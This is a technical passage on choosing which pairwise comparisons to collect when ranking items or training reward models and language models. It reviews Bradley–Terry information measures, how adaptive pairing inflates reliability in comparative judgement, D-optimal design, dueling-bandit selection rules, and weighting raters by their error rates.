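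**Maximizing expected information.** The software fits scores to the answers so far, estimates how much each possible comparison would reduce the uncertainty in those scores, asks for the comparison that would reduce it most, and fits the scores again. The simplest version picks the pair with the closest scores, which is the pair with the highest *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the predicted probability that the first item wins.

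Choosing the most evenly matched pair ignores how precisely the scores are already known. If the estimated gap between two items has variance *v* and the predicted win rate is *p*, one more comparison reduces the variance to about *v* / (1 + *vp*(1 − *p*)). For two evenly matched answers that raters have compared many times, *v* might be only 0.1, and another comparison would lower it to 0.098. For a pair that nobody has compared, *v* might be 4 and *p* might be 90%. One comparison would lower that variance to 2.9, so this pair is a much better choice even though its outcome is easier to predict.

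### When active selection saves the most

Random pairing gives every item about the same number of comparisons, and that number has to be high enough to settle the closest call. Heckel and colleagues compared the two approaches for finding the top *k* of *n* items. Let *d* be the difference in average win rate between the last item that qualifies and the first that doesn't, and let *d*ᵢ be the difference between item *i* and the nearest item on the other side of the cut-off. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the number of comparisons needed is

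random pairs: *n* / *d*²

active selection: the sum of 1 / *d*ᵢ² over all the items.

Suppose 100 items have win rates spaced evenly, *d* apart, and we want the top ten. Random pairing needs 100 / *d*² comparisons, and active selection needs about 3.2 / *d*², roughly 30 times fewer. This advantage grows with the number of items. It disappears if the top ten share one win rate and the other 90 share another, because every item is then equally far from the cut-off.

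Active selection also adds little when the goal is a full ranking of evenly spaced items. Every item has a neighbour at distance *d*, so both formulas give about 100 / *d*². It helps more when some items are far from the rest and others are close together.

*On Sample Complexity Upper and Lower Bounds for Exact Ranking* (Ren, Liu and Shroff, 2019) studies how many comparisons it takes to get the whole order exactly right. The number needed to place an item grows with 1/Δ², where the item and its closest rival split their comparisons (½ + Δ) to (½ − Δ). If 98 items each split 60–40 with their closest rival, and the remaining two split 51–49 with each other, placing those two would take about twice as many comparisons as placing the other 98. Few annotation projects need to know the order of two answers that close, so it makes sense to stop once the remaining errors would be harmless.

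Heckel and colleagues proved that assuming the Bradley–Terry model reduces the number of comparisons by at most a logarithmic factor if no outcome is nearly certain, even though the model lets an algorithm use indirect comparisons. For any possible set of average win rates, some Bradley–Terry model produces the same rates, and ranking under that model is about as hard as ranking without any assumptions. Ren and colleagues likewise found that their lower limit has the same form with or without the Bradley–Terry assumption.

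These results describe how the number of comparisons needed grows. They don't rule out reducing that number by a constant fraction, such as a third, which would matter to a project with a fixed budget.

When most outcomes are nearly certain, a model can help much more. Sorting then needs a number of comparisons proportional to *n* log *n*, while elimination with random opponents needs about *n*² log *n*. In simulations of finding the best of ten items, Heckel and colleagues compared elimination with two algorithms designed for models such as Bradley–Terry. Those algorithms needed fewer comparisons than elimination only when some win probabilities were very close to 1. When they replaced some probabilities with random numbers, so that the model no longer held, both algorithms failed much more often, while elimination kept working.

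Sato (2025), in *Interestingness First Classifiers*, tried the elimination algorithm and found it barely more accurate than making random comparisons and counting wins. Counting was faster because all the comparisons could run at once. The test was very small, with five features to rank in one dataset, seven in another, and at most 256 comparisons per method. A language model made each comparison by judging which feature would be the more interesting basis for a prediction.

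The margin of error probably explains the result. With five items, 256 comparisons are enough for 51 rounds. At that point, the method with the published formula accepts or rejects an item only if its win rate differs from the relevant rival's by more than 1.5, which is impossible because win rates lie between 0 and 1. If Sato used this formula, the "active" method never dropped an item and made the same kind of random comparisons as the simple count.

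Heckel and colleagues call the constants in their published margin very conservative and used a smaller margin in their own experiments. For 100 items and a 10% tolerated chance of error, their method can't eliminate anything until about 21,500 comparisons with the published margin, or about 900 with the smaller one. A project with a budget of 1,000 comparisons would therefore gain almost nothing from either version, even though the savings should eventually be large in theory.

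### Swiss InfoGain

*Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment* (Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos, 2025) proposes Swiss InfoGain, a method for smaller budgets that combines tournament rounds with information-based pairing. It pairs items at random in the first round. After that, it prefers pairs with a high *p*(1 − *p*), even if the two items have different numbers of points, and it stops when no informative pairs are left.

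They tested it only in simulation. They gave 100 artificial items true values drawn from a normal distribution with a mean of 1,000 and a standard deviation of 200, then generated wins, losses and ties from those values. They measured success by the correlation between estimated and true values.

Comparing all 4,950 pairs once gave a correlation of about 0.96. Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos report that Swiss InfoGain achieved a higher correlation with a ninth as many comparisons. They also report that a Bradley–Terry model fitted to random pairs needed more than 17,500 comparisons to overtake Swiss InfoGain, and they describe this difference as an 86% gain in data efficiency.

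The comparison counts for Swiss InfoGain conflict. In the first experiment, it supposedly used about 550 comparisons, the basis for the claim that it needs only a ninth of all pairs. In the second, it needed "fewer than 2500" on average, and the 86% figure depends on that number (1 − 2,500 / 17,500 = 0.86). If 2,500 is right, the method used about half of all pairs, which is far less impressive than a ninth. The printed algorithm doesn't show which count is right, because it compares every pair in every round and has no step that discards uninformative ones.

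The formula for generating the answers is also inconsistent. Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos say they use the Elo system, but they print the formula with *e* where Elo has 10:

| Difference in value | Printed formula | Their text | Standard Elo |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 56% | 64% | 64% |
| 200 | 62% | 72% | 76% |
| 400 | 73% | about 90% | 91% |

The choice of formula affects how noisy the simulated raters are. At a difference of 200, they pick the worse item 38% of the time under the printed formula and 24% of the time under standard Elo, before allowing for ties. The code is public, so readers can check which version the researchers ran.

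It is difficult to tell why Swiss InfoGain did well, because each method in the test combines a way of choosing pairs with a way of scoring items. Swiss InfoGain scores items with Elo updates, while the main baseline chooses pairs at random and scores items with a Bradley–Terry model. Fitting the same model to both sets of pairs would isolate the effect of the pairing. The baseline may also have been at a disadvantage because its scores came from only 20 small adjustment steps, which probably weren't enough to reach the best fit with 550 comparisons.

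The pure Swiss tournament also beat the baseline at small budgets, so the general idea is plausible. A method based on Quicksort did much worse. Swiss rounds would also have a drawback in a real project, because raters must finish each round before starting the next, whereas the developer can prepare random pairs in advance.

### How adaptive pairing inflates reliability

Schools encountered a more serious problem with active selection years earlier. In adaptive comparative judgement, software chooses pairs of essays or portfolios that seem close in quality, and examiners decide which of the two is better. Kimbell, whose university helped to develop the method, describes a 2009 trial in which 28 judges made 3,416 comparisons of 357 design portfolios, about 5% of the possible pairs. After four Swiss rounds, the software aimed for pairs whose estimated scores were 0.67 apart. The stronger portfolio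 should win such a pair about two times in three, and the comparison provides about 90% as much information as one between evenly matched portfolios.

The trial reported a reliability of 0.95. This figure was the scale separation reliability (SSR), which estimates how much of the variation in the scores is real:

SSR = (SD² − MSE) / SD².

SD is the standard deviation of the estimated scores, and MSE is the average of their squared standard errors. In the trial, SD was 4.45 times the typical standard error, so SSR was 1 − 1 / 4.45² = 0.95.

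The formula works only if the standard errors account for all the error in the scores, and with adaptive pairing they don't. Suppose all the essays are equally good and every judge decides by flipping a coin. After one round, half the essays have won by luck. If the next pairs are random, about half of them match a winner with a loser. The earlier loser wins about half of these comparisons, which pulls the scores back together.

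Swiss pairing matches winners with winners and losers with losers. If all the essays are equally good, an essay that wins again gets credit for beating a strong opponent, even though that opponent also won by luck. The essays that appear best and worst seldom meet, so few comparisons can show that they are equally good. The estimated scores spread out, which increases SD², while the standard errors stay fairly small because the model assigns high information to comparisons between essays with similar scores. SSR therefore rises even though the scores reflect only luck.

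Bramley and Wheadon's *The reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgment* (2015) showed in simulations that scale separation reliability (SSR) could exceed 0.8 for completely random judgments. Many researchers treat 0.7 as acceptable, so random judgments could meet their threshold.

The same stretching happens when the items really differ. Hamilton and Tawn (2024), in *Parameter estimation methods in Comparative Judgement*, point out that the Bradley–Terry model gives the same scores for the same answers, however the pairs were chosen. Adaptive pairing causes bias because it makes sets of answers that produce extreme scores more likely, and the usual fitting procedure cannot correct for this.

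### The same essays with adaptive and random pairs

Alastair Pollitt, who had proposed adaptive comparative judgement, objected that Bramley's simulations didn't represent real data. Bramley and Sylvia Vitello responded by testing the method on 150 English essays from the GCSE, an exam that pupils in England take at 16. According to *Is comparative judgement just a quick form of multiple marking*, the essays were diary entries or blog posts of about 500 words.

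One group of 18 examiners judged pairs chosen by an adaptive algorithm, and a separate group of 16 judged random pairs. Most of the first group also compared 20 of the essays with nearly all of one another. Hamilton and Tawn give the figures:

| | Adaptive pairs | Random pairs | All comparisons together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons per essay | 14.4 | 13.3 | 31.3 |
| Standard deviation of scores | 4.65 | 1.77 | 1.52 |

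The essays were the same, so the much wider spread with adaptive pairs must come mostly from the method or from differences between the two groups of examiners. The method is the more likely cause, because the spread shrank to 1.52 when the model was fitted to all the comparisons combined.

Scale separation reliability (SSR) was 0.97 for the adaptive pairs. *The effect of adaptivity on the reliability coefficient in comparative judgement* (Vitello and Bramley, 2017) used the comparisons among the 20 essays to estimate how much the scale had stretched. It estimated the corrected reliability at 0.82, compared with 0.70 for random pairs. The final figures were 0.84 and 0.72, respectively.

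Adaptive pairing may still have produced more reliable scores, though by much less than one would infer from the figure of 0.97. But the scores from random pairs correlated slightly more strongly with the principal examiner's marks, both for the same essays and for other essays by the same pupils, so on this evidence adaptive pairing didn't make the scores more valid.

### Correcting the problem

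Digital Assess, the company that ran the adaptive software, found a similar problem with essays for the International Baccalaureate. When two teams of judges ranked the same essays in separate sessions, SSR was 0.95, but the two teams' results correlated at only 0.64. Two earlier studies of mathematics work found correlations of 0.86 and 0.87 with an SSR of about 0.9, so SSR isn't always inflated this much.

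The company's researchers accepted Bramley's criticism and ran their own simulations. Kimbell reports that they recommended pairing items at least 1.5 to 2.5 points apart on the estimated scale. They also advised ignoring SSR until every item has been through 15 rounds with a gap of 1.5, or 12 rounds with a gap of 2.5. Bramley agreed that a gap of 1.5 and 15 rounds should remove the inflation, but asked whether adaptive pairing was still worth it.

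The information formula suggests that adaptive pairing often has little advantage over random pairing. When two items' scores differ by 1.5, the better item wins 82% of the time and a comparison provides 0.15 units of information. That is only about a fifth more than the average for random pairs when the scores have a standard deviation of 1.9. At a gap of 2.5, a comparison provides 0.07 units, which is less than the random average. The true loss is probably smaller, because estimated gaps tend to be larger than the true ones, especially early on. The developers' simulations did show a large benefit when judges distinguished the items very consistently, with adaptive pairing able to reach a given level of true reliability ten rounds sooner than random pairing.

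Hamilton and Tawn propose correcting the scores instead of the pairing. Their first remedy is a penalty that has the same effect as giving each item a small fraction of a win over every other item. On the adaptive GCSE data, this reduced the standard deviation from 4.60 to 1.91, and a stronger version reduced it to 1.43. The penalty in the most widely used software for comparative judgement reduced it only to 3.76.

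Their second remedy estimates the stretching directly. The software treats the estimated scores as the truth, simulates the whole session many times with the same pairing rule, and subtracts the average overshoot from the original estimates. If an item with an estimated score of 2 averages 2.6 in the simulations, its corrected score is 1.4. In tests with 100 artificial items and 20 Swiss rounds, this removed nearly all the bias. The method requires the exact pairing rule, so Hamilton and Tawn couldn't apply it to the GCSE essays, because the details of that algorithm weren't available.

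### What to report

The broadest evidence on reliability is *Comparative judgement as a research tool* (Kinnear, Jones and Davies, 2025), which reanalysed 101 sets of comparisons, mostly from education. Scale separation reliability (SSR) averaged 0.92 in the 19 adaptive sessions and 0.85 in the 32 non-adaptive sessions with a similar number of comparisons per item. The sessions involved different items and judges, so the inflation of SSR by adaptive selection may not explain the whole difference.

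For non-adaptive sessions, they recommend collecting ten times as many comparisons as there are items, or 1,000 for 100 items, so that each item appears in about 20. They also recommend an SSR of at least 0.8 instead of the usual 0.7. They chose 0.8 because the split-half correlation was above 0.7 in 32 of the 35 sessions where one half's judgments had an SSR above 0.8.

These guidelines rest on the 64 sessions that were definitely non-adaptive. RM Compare, which sells adaptive software, nevertheless presents recent research on reliability as good news for its users in *Fewer Comparisons, Higher Bar*. In *Tackling Reliability in Adaptive Comparative Judgement*, it credits Bramley's criticism with improving its product and says the results are now "genuinely reliable". A buyer should ask for evidence that doesn't depend on SSR.

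SSR can mislead even with random pairs. *On the Bias and Stability of the Results of Comparative Judgment* (2021) cites earlier research which found that SSR can overestimate reliability when raters apply different standards or when the items differ little. More comparisons don't always produce a high SSR. Kinnear and colleagues reanalysed three taste tests, of coffee, ice cream and pizza, in which SSR stayed below 0.8 despite more than 100 comparisons per item, perhaps because people's tastes differ.

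The most convincing way to check the reliability of an adaptive project's scores is to correlate the scores of two separate teams, each with its own adaptive session. Splitting one team's answers afterwards is less convincing, because both halves affected which pairs were chosen. If an essay wins in one half, the software gives it stronger opponents in the other, which can raise its score there too.

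If a second team is too expensive, the project can fit the scores without some randomly chosen pairs and report how well the scores predict the results of those pairs. It can also run its pairing rule on coin-flip answers before hiring anyone. If this produces an SSR of 0.8, the same value from real raters is no evidence that they agree. Readers also need to know the pairing rule, the number of comparisons per item and any penalty used in the fitting, because the same answers can produce very different scales.

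## Choosing comparisons to train a model

When the aim is to rank 100 fixed items, a comparison is useful if it helps to place one of them. A reward model has to score new answers to new prompts, so a comparison is useful for training only if what the model learns from it carries over to other answers. A rater's choice between two poems might show that people dislike forced rhymes, which would help the model score later poems that rhyme, or it might depend on a single line that will never appear again.

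The pool of possible comparisons is also much larger. Ten answers to each of 500 prompts make 22,500 pairs, and the developer can always generate more, because generating an answer costs far less than paying someone to judge it. The developer has to decide which few thousand pairs to send to raters.

### D-optimal design

The classical approach comes from the statistics of planning experiments. It describes each answer by a list of numbers, called features, and assumes that the answer's latent score is a weighted sum of them. In a reward model, the features are usually the outputs of the last layer before the score. Liu and colleagues list 4,096 features for the language model LLaMA 7B and 8,192 for LLaMA 70B. The model can learn from a comparison only about the features on which the two answers differ.

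Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, give the formula for the Bradley–Terry model. If **d** is the difference between the two answers' features and *p* is the predicted chance that the first answer wins, the comparison adds

*p*(1 − *p*) · **dd**ᵀ

to an information matrix. The first factor is the information formula from the previous section. The second, **dd**ᵀ, is a table of the products of all the entries in **d**, and it records which features the comparison tests. The inverse of the whole matrix approximates the variances and covariances of the errors in the estimated weights. D-optimal design picks the pairs that make the matrix's determinant as large as possible, which makes the region of plausible weights as small as possible.

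Suppose there are two features, accuracy and detail, and each has a weight of 1. Raters have already made ten comparisons between answers that differ by one point in accuracy only, and two between answers that differ by one point in detail only. One more comparison would increase the determinant by these amounts:

| Next pair | Difference in accuracy, detail | Predicted win rate | Increase in determinant |
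|---|---|---|---|
| One answer is more accurate | 1, 0 | 73% | 10% |
| One answer is more detailed | 0, 1 | 73% | 50% |
| One answer is better on both | 1, 1 | 88% | 32% |
| One is more accurate, the other more detailed | 1, −1 | 50% | 76% |
| Near-copies | 0.1, −0.1 | 50% | 0.8% |

A comparison on detail is more informative than another on accuracy, because raters have made fewer comparisons on detail. The best pair has one item that is more accurate and another that is more detailed. Its outcome is uncertain, and the rater's choice helps estimate the weights of both features. The outcome is just as uncertain for two nearly identical items, but the choice between them provides almost no information about the weights.

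*Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that finding the best set of *n* pairs exactly is a hard combinatorial problem. But repeatedly adding the best remaining pair is fast and gives a good approximation, because the logarithm of the determinant has diminishing returns. The paper cites a 1960 theorem by Kiefer and Wolfowitz, which implies that in an ordinary linear model, D-optimal design also minimizes the largest error variance among the candidates. With *k* features and *n* judgments, that variance is at best *k*/*n* times the variance of one judgment. A model with 4,096 features would need about 41,000 judgments to reduce it to a tenth of one judgment's variance. *Optimal Design for Human Preference Elicitation* (2024) extends the approach to ranked lists of answers with a method called Dope.

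Shen and colleagues compared eight selection rules, using three language models and two datasets of prompts about helpfulness and harmlessness. In each round they drew 500 prompts, selected between 125 and 1,000 pairs, and retrained the reward model. They used existing reward models instead of human raters. D-optimal design and a variant that also accounts for comparisons from earlier rounds performed best and varied least between runs. Both worked better with small batches and frequent retraining.

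Features from a reward model may not suit the language model that the developer wants to train. *ActiveDPO* (Lin, Verma and colleagues, 2025) argues that different language models need different preference data. Its method describes each answer by its gradient, the list of changes to the language model's parameters that would raise the answer's score. It selects the pair whose difference in gradients is least like those of the pairs already selected. Gradients are very long lists, so the method compresses each one to a fixed length, such as 8,192 numbers. It also rescales them all to the same magnitude, because long answers tend to have smaller gradients and the method would otherwise favour short answers.

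### Uncertainty sampling and dueling bandits

Uncertainty sampling is simpler because it ignores the features and picks the pair whose predicted outcome is closest to 50–50. But as with a fixed set of items, this rule doesn't distinguish between two answers known to be equally good and two answers that the model has little information about.

An ensemble can tell these cases apart. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) attach 100 small networks to one reward model, each with different random starting weights, and pick the pair on which the networks' predictions vary most. If all 100 networks predict 50%, the variance is zero. If half predict 10% and half predict 90%, the average is still 50%, but a rater's choice would show which half is closer to the truth. In one example, the task is to classify a comment about drinking water as positive or negative.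 The pair "Positive." and "Positive sentiment." was the least informative, and the pair "positive" and "Neutral." was the most informative.

Other selection rules come from the dueling bandit problem. In an ordinary bandit problem, a player tries to find the best of several options while choosing poor ones as rarely as possible. In the dueling version, each trial reveals only which of two options is better. Here, the options are the candidate answers to a prompt.

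Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, tested three existing dueling bandit rules and designed two rules of their own, DRTS and DeltaUCB. Suppose an ensemble estimates the scores of four answers as 2.0 ± 0.3 for A, 1.8 ± 0.3 for B, 0 ± 1.5 for C and −2.0 ± 0.3 for D. The rules would select these pairs:

| Rule | How it works | Pair selected |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty sampling | Picks the pair closest to 50–50 | A and B |
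| Double Thompson sampling (DTS) | Draws two random sets of plausible scores and takes the best answer from each | Usually A and B |
| MaxMinLCB | Takes the answer with the best worst-case chance of winning, and its toughest rival | A and B |
| InfoMax | Picks the pair with the widest range of plausible win rates | B and C |
| Double reversed Thompson sampling (DRTS) | Draws two random sets of plausible scores and takes the best answer from one and the worst from the other | Usually A and D |
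| DeltaUCB | Picks the pair with the highest optimistic win rate | A and D |

DTS and MaxMinLCB suit tasks where the goal is to find the best answer while avoiding bad ones during the search. An annotation project collects comparisons to train a model, so including a bad answer is fine if comparing it with a good one helps the model learn.

### Near-ties or large gaps?

The information formula gives high scores to near-ties, but people judge these pairs least reliably. In the small three-day repeat test described earlier, people erred in about 15% of their "much better" judgments and 29% of their "slightly better" judgments, assuming their errors were independent.

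Under the Bradley–Terry model, labels that favour the worse answer are informative, because a 55–45 split over many similar pairs shows that the two answers in each pair have close scores. But estimating such a split takes many labels. If a large language model trains on one label per pair, 45 of every 100 labels on these pairs push it towards the slightly worse answer. Each wrong label does little harm, since the two answers are almost equally good, but 45 of the 55 correct labels only cancel out the wrong ones.

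The formula also favours near-ties much less when the aim is to learn a weight. For one feature, the information about its weight is *p*(1 − *p*) multiplied by the square of the difference in that feature. If the weight is 1, a difference of 0.2 gives 0.01 units of information, 1 gives 0.20, 2.4 gives 0.44, and 5 gives only 0.17. The most informative pair has a difference of about 2.4, which means the better answer wins about 92% of the time. So even classical theory can favour a fairly large gap, up to a point.

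The delta learning hypothesis, proposed in 2025, holds that the difference in quality between two answers matters more for training than how good either of them is. DeltaQwen, a method based on this hypothesis, uses no judgments. It pairs an answer from the 32-billion-parameter version of the language model Qwen 3 with one from the 0.6-billion-parameter version, and assumes that the larger model's answer is better.

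### ActiveUltraFeedback

DRTS and DeltaUCB apply the same idea, but they estimate the gap for each prompt and then ask a judge which answer is better. Melikidze and colleagues tested them as follows:

1. Thirty language models from 12 families each answered every prompt.
2. An ensemble reward model estimated each answer's score and the uncertainty of that estimate.
3. A selection rule picked two of the 30 answers.
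4. A large language model, acting as the judge, rated both answers from 1 to 5 on truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness and instruction following. The answer with the higher average won.
5. The ensemble trained on the new results before the next batch of prompts.

To compare the resulting datasets, the researchers used each one to train a new reward model and, separately, to train an 8-billion-parameter language model with DPO. They tested the reward models on RewardBench 2 and the language models on four benchmarks covering mathematics, instruction following, truthfulness and general helpfulness. The table shows the improvement over the starting model, on a scale from 0 to 1:

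| Selection rule | Answers judged per prompt | Language model, average of four tests | Reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random pair | 2 | +0.046 | +0.278 |
| Best and worst of all 30 | 30 | +0.111 | +0.318 |
| DeltaQwen | 0 | +0.137 | +0.100 |
| InfoMax | 2 | +0.016 | +0.297 |
| DTS | 2 | +0.023 | +0.224 |
| MaxMinLCB | 2 | +0.016 | +0.230 |
| DRTS | 2 | +0.127 | +0.312 |
| DeltaUCB | 2 | +0.120 | +0.339 |

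The researchers treat differences of at least 0.008 in the language model column and 0.02 in the reward model column as significant. By that standard, all three dueling bandit rules were worse than random selection for training the language model. DTS and MaxMinLCB found good answers but compared them with other good answers. DRTS and DeltaUCB did about as well as judging all 30 answers to find the best and the worst.

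DRTS and DeltaUCB also needed less data. Language models trained on 5,000 to 10,000 pairs from either method scored higher than models trained on 60,000 pairs selected at random or by the dueling bandit rules. This result is the basis for the claim of equal or better results with one-sixth of the annotations. The reduction was much smaller for reward models, which needed about 40,000 pairs to match training on the full dataset without active selection.

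More than half of DRTS's advantage over random pairs in the language model tests comes from one AI-judged benchmark, AlpacaEval 2. DRTS was also ahead on the other three benchmarks, by 0.02 to 0.09. The advantage held for three other collections of prompts. When either of two other methods replaced DPO, DRTS and DeltaUCB were still among the best rules, but random selection came closer to them when the dataset was large.

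DeltaQwen, which needs no judgments, trained the language model slightly better than DRTS did. But its dataset produced by far the worst reward model and did much less well with the alternatives to DPO. Melikidze and colleagues attribute this to the dataset's lack of variety, since every pair comes from the same two models.

### When random pairs do as well

*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) is much less favourable to active selection. It studies online DPO, in which the language model being trained writes the candidate answers, a judge labels some pairs, and the model trains on them before writing more.

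Their selection rule first picks the prompts for which the model's answers have the highest entropy, meaning that the model gives a low probability to each answer it writes. Among these prompts, it then picks the pairs of answers with the largest difference in DPO's implicit score. The rule is therefore also gap-seeking, although Oh and colleagues describe it as uncertainty-based.

In one experiment, researchers trained four language models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters, using several reward models and versions of GPT-5 as judges. Compared with random pairs, actively selected pairs did not consistently increase how often a judge preferred the trained model's answers to the starting model's. Active selection also made each cycle of selecting, labelling and training take about 20 times as long. Machines supplied the labels in this experiment. Human labelling would take up much more of each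 cycle, so the relative delay would be smaller, but there would still be no consistent gain to justify it.

Oh and colleagues report in their abstract that active selection did not reduce collapse or variance significantly better than random selection, but it seemed to help one fragile model, Gemma-2B. When Gemma-2B trained on harmlessness with random pairs, its average accuracy on seven general benchmarks fell by 9.6 percentage points with one judge and 12.4 with another. The standard deviations were 15.9 and 14.1, which suggests that some training runs collapsed while others were fine. With active selection, the average changes were +0.1 and −0.4 points, with standard deviations below 1. The effect was much smaller for Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-3B.

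The judges' preferences did not show these collapses. With a weak reward model as the judge, some trained models won more than 90% of comparisons while losing over 10 points of benchmark accuracy. Anyone tracking only the win rate would have counted those runs as successes.

### Why the results differ

ActiveUltraFeedback could choose among answers from 30 models of very different sizes, so many prompts had both an excellent answer and a poor one, a contrast that a random pair would often miss. In the online DPO study, one small model writes all the candidates. They are probably closer in quality, so a selection rule has less room to improve on random pairs.

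The rules also measured the gap differently. ActiveUltraFeedback used a separate reward model to find answers that differed in quality, then trained a language model that had not yet been trained on those pairs. Oh and colleagues' rule used scores from the model being trained. If that model already scores one answer far above the other, the pair changes the model a lot only if the judge prefers the lower-scored answer, because the DPO loss is small when the judge agrees with the model.

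Finally, the studies measured different outcomes. Oh and colleagues mainly measured win rates against the starting model and whether the trained model kept its general abilities, while most of ActiveUltraFeedback's language model tests measured improvement on specific skills. Running DRTS on one model's own answers, and Oh and colleagues' rule on answers from 30 models, would show how much each difference matters.

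Results from Asghari and colleagues suggest that active selection can still work when one model writes all the candidates. For each prompt, their 9-billion-parameter model wrote 16 answers, and the ensemble picked the pair on which its predictions varied most. With fewer than 20,000 labels, the trained model matched one trained conventionally on 200,000 labels, all collected in advance.

Active selection accounts for only part of this tenfold saving. Asghari and colleagues also updated both the reward model and the language model after every 64 labels, and slightly changed the training rule, which prevented a late drop in performance. With these changes, training on randomly chosen pairs already did much better than conventional training, and active selection improved on that. They also predict a thousandfold saving at one million labels, but this is an extrapolation from fitted curves.

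Asghari and colleagues' rule resembles InfoMax, which did badly in ActiveUltraFeedback's language model test. The training method may explain the difference in results. Asghari and colleagues used the labels to train a reward model, and InfoMax's pairs also produced a fairly good reward model in ActiveUltraFeedback (+0.297, against +0.278 for random pairs). DPO trains the language model directly on the chosen and rejected answers, so it may depend more on a clear difference between them. If so, a project should choose its training method before choosing which pairs to label.

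### Judges that were not people

ActiveUltraFeedback and *Random Is Hard to Beat* both used AI judges, so neither shows how human error varies from pair to pair. The main argument for choosing pairs with a large gap in quality is that people label them more accurately. An AI judge that rates each answer separately, as in ActiveUltraFeedback, doesn't get tired or skim the second answer, and the other answer can't affect its rating.

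Asghari and colleagues simulated noisy choices by drawing them from the Bradley–Terry model, using a large reward model's scores. The simulated raters erred exactly as the selection method assumes, with the chance of an error depending only on the gap between the two answers' scores. Human raters also make mistakes because an answer is long or technical, or because they share a misconception. If a reward model has learned to overrate fluent answers, a rule that favors large gaps may pair a fluent false answer with a clumsy true one, and the raters may confidently pick the false one.

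In a pilot, the developer could have people judge a few hundred pairs twice, with predicted gaps between the two items ranging from tiny to very large, and check how often they repeat their choices. Including some pairs with known correct answers would also reveal errors that people share.

### How many labels does it take?

The goal of D-optimal design is to estimate all the weights precisely, which may be more than a developer needs. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (Zhao and Jun, 2026) sets the narrower goal of predicting the preferred answer in every candidate pair.

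Suppose the estimated gap is 3 ± 2 for one pair and 0.2 ± 0.5 for another. The first estimate is less precise, so a rule that only reduces uncertainty would ask about that pair. But even the lowest plausible gap, 1, has the same answer winning, so the question is already settled. The second gap could be positive or negative. Zhao and Jun's simple rule asks about the pair with the highest value of

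margin of error − size of the estimated gap,

which is −1 for the first pair and 0.3 for the second.

To show how many labels this can save, they consider *d* pairs that each test a different feature. The gap is 1 for every pair except one, which has a small gap ε. A rule that spreads its questions to reduce the largest uncertainty needs about *d*/ε² labels, because it keeps collecting labels for every pair until the hardest one is settled. Their rule needs about *d* + 1/ε². With 100 pairs and ε = 0.1, that is 10,000 labels versus 200, ignoring constants and logarithms.

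They also prove a more general result for a second, more complex algorithm. The main term in the number of labels it needs is

ρ* = min over designs of the max over pairs of (variance of the estimated gap) / (true gap)²,

where a design is a way of dividing the questions among the pairs and the variance is what that design would give per label. A pair is expensive if its gap is small or if few other comparisons test the same features. No algorithm that reliably gets every pair right can do much better, as long as no outcome is nearly certain. By their formula, ρ* is at most about 1.2 times the corresponding lower limit if the largest true gap is 2, but it could be about 19 times that limit if the largest gap is 5.

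Zhao and Jun tested the simple rule on human choices from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness dataset, training a linear reward model on fixed features from Gemma 2. D-optimal design did well early but then improved little, whereas uncertainty sampling started slowly and caught up. The simple rule did best throughout, which makes sense because its formula combines the other two methods' criteria. D-optimal design did best in Shen and colleagues' test, but they used labels from reward models and retrained a neural network after each batch.

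Like exact ranking, trying to get every pair right uses many labels on near-ties whose order hardly matters. Zhao and Jun acknowledge that they have not shown how a more accurate reward model affects the language model trained with it.

### Choosing pairs for the final model

Han, Goyal and Ma (2026), in *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*, address that question for DPO. They measure success by the average true score of the final model's answers, minus the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model. With *n* labels, the shortfall from the best achievable result is roughly proportional to

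tr(*I* Σ⁻¹) / *n*.

Σ measures how thoroughly the selected pairs test each direction of change in the model's parameters. *I* measures how strongly a change in each direction would affect the answers the final model is likely to give. The trace, tr, adds up the diagonal entries of the product, so an error counts heavily only if it affects likely answers.

Suppose an error in the weight on accuracy harms the final model nine times as much as an equal error in the weight on formatting, and each comparison tests one or the other. D-optimal design divides the comparisons equally, which gives a trace of 9/0.5 + 1/0.5 = 20. The best division assigns three quarters of them to accuracy, which gives a trace of 9/0.75 + 1/0.25 = 16, so it matches the equal division with 20% fewer labels.

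Han and colleagues prove upper and lower limits of this form, so no other way of using the same labels could do better by more than a constant factor. Their Σ leaves out *p*(1 − *p*), which depends on how close a comparison is to a tie. They can absorb this factor into the constant because they assume that scores are bounded and no outcome is nearly certain. The theory therefore helps a developer decide which features to test, but not how large the gap in quality should be.

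The ideal design also depends on the parameters of the best possible final model, which nobody knows in advance. Han and colleagues use the starting model's parameters instead and prove that this works nearly as well if training doesn't change them much. The developer can then select all the pairs before any labelling begins, which suits projects that send their data to annotators in one batch.

In a simulation with 12 features, this method reduced the shortfall by 4–44% compared with Dope, depending on the number of labels, and by 58–61% compared with a one-batch version of ActiveDPO. Han and colleagues then trained Pythia-2.8B, a small language model, on 50% or 60% of the 160,800 human-labelled pairs in Anthropic's training data. GPT-4.1 chose the answers of models trained on the selected pairs more often than those of models trained on the same number of arbitrary pairs. In these language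 model experiments, they did not compare their method with D-optimal design, uncertainty sampling or a rule that seeks large gaps.

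## Telling careful raters from careless ones

A common safeguard against careless raters is to ask several people each question and take the majority answer. In the earlier example of 80% agreement, this cut the error rate from 11.3% for one rater to 3.5% for three, as long as their errors were independent.

The benefit of a majority vote disappears if one of the three raters is guessing. When the two careful raters agree, the guesser can't change the result. When they disagree, the guesser's vote decides it and is right half the time. The majority then errs 11.3% of the time, the same rate as one careful rater working alone. With two guessers and one careful rater, the majority errs 31% of the time, so the project would get more accurate labels by using only the careful rater's.

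If we knew each rater's error rate, *e*, we could weight the votes. When errors are independent and there are two equally likely answers, the best weight is log((1 − *e*)/*e*). A rater who errs 11.3% of the time gets a weight of 2.06, one who errs 30% of the time gets 0.85, and one who guesses at random gets 0, so the first rater would outvote two of the second kind. But error rates are hard to learn when nobody has the right answers.

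### Estimating error rates without an answer key

Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, addressed this problem for medical records, where observers make mistakes and the patient's true condition may never become known. Their method starts from a first guess, such as the majority vote, and then alternates between two steps:

1. Use the current error rates to calculate, for each item, how likely each possible answer is to be the true one.
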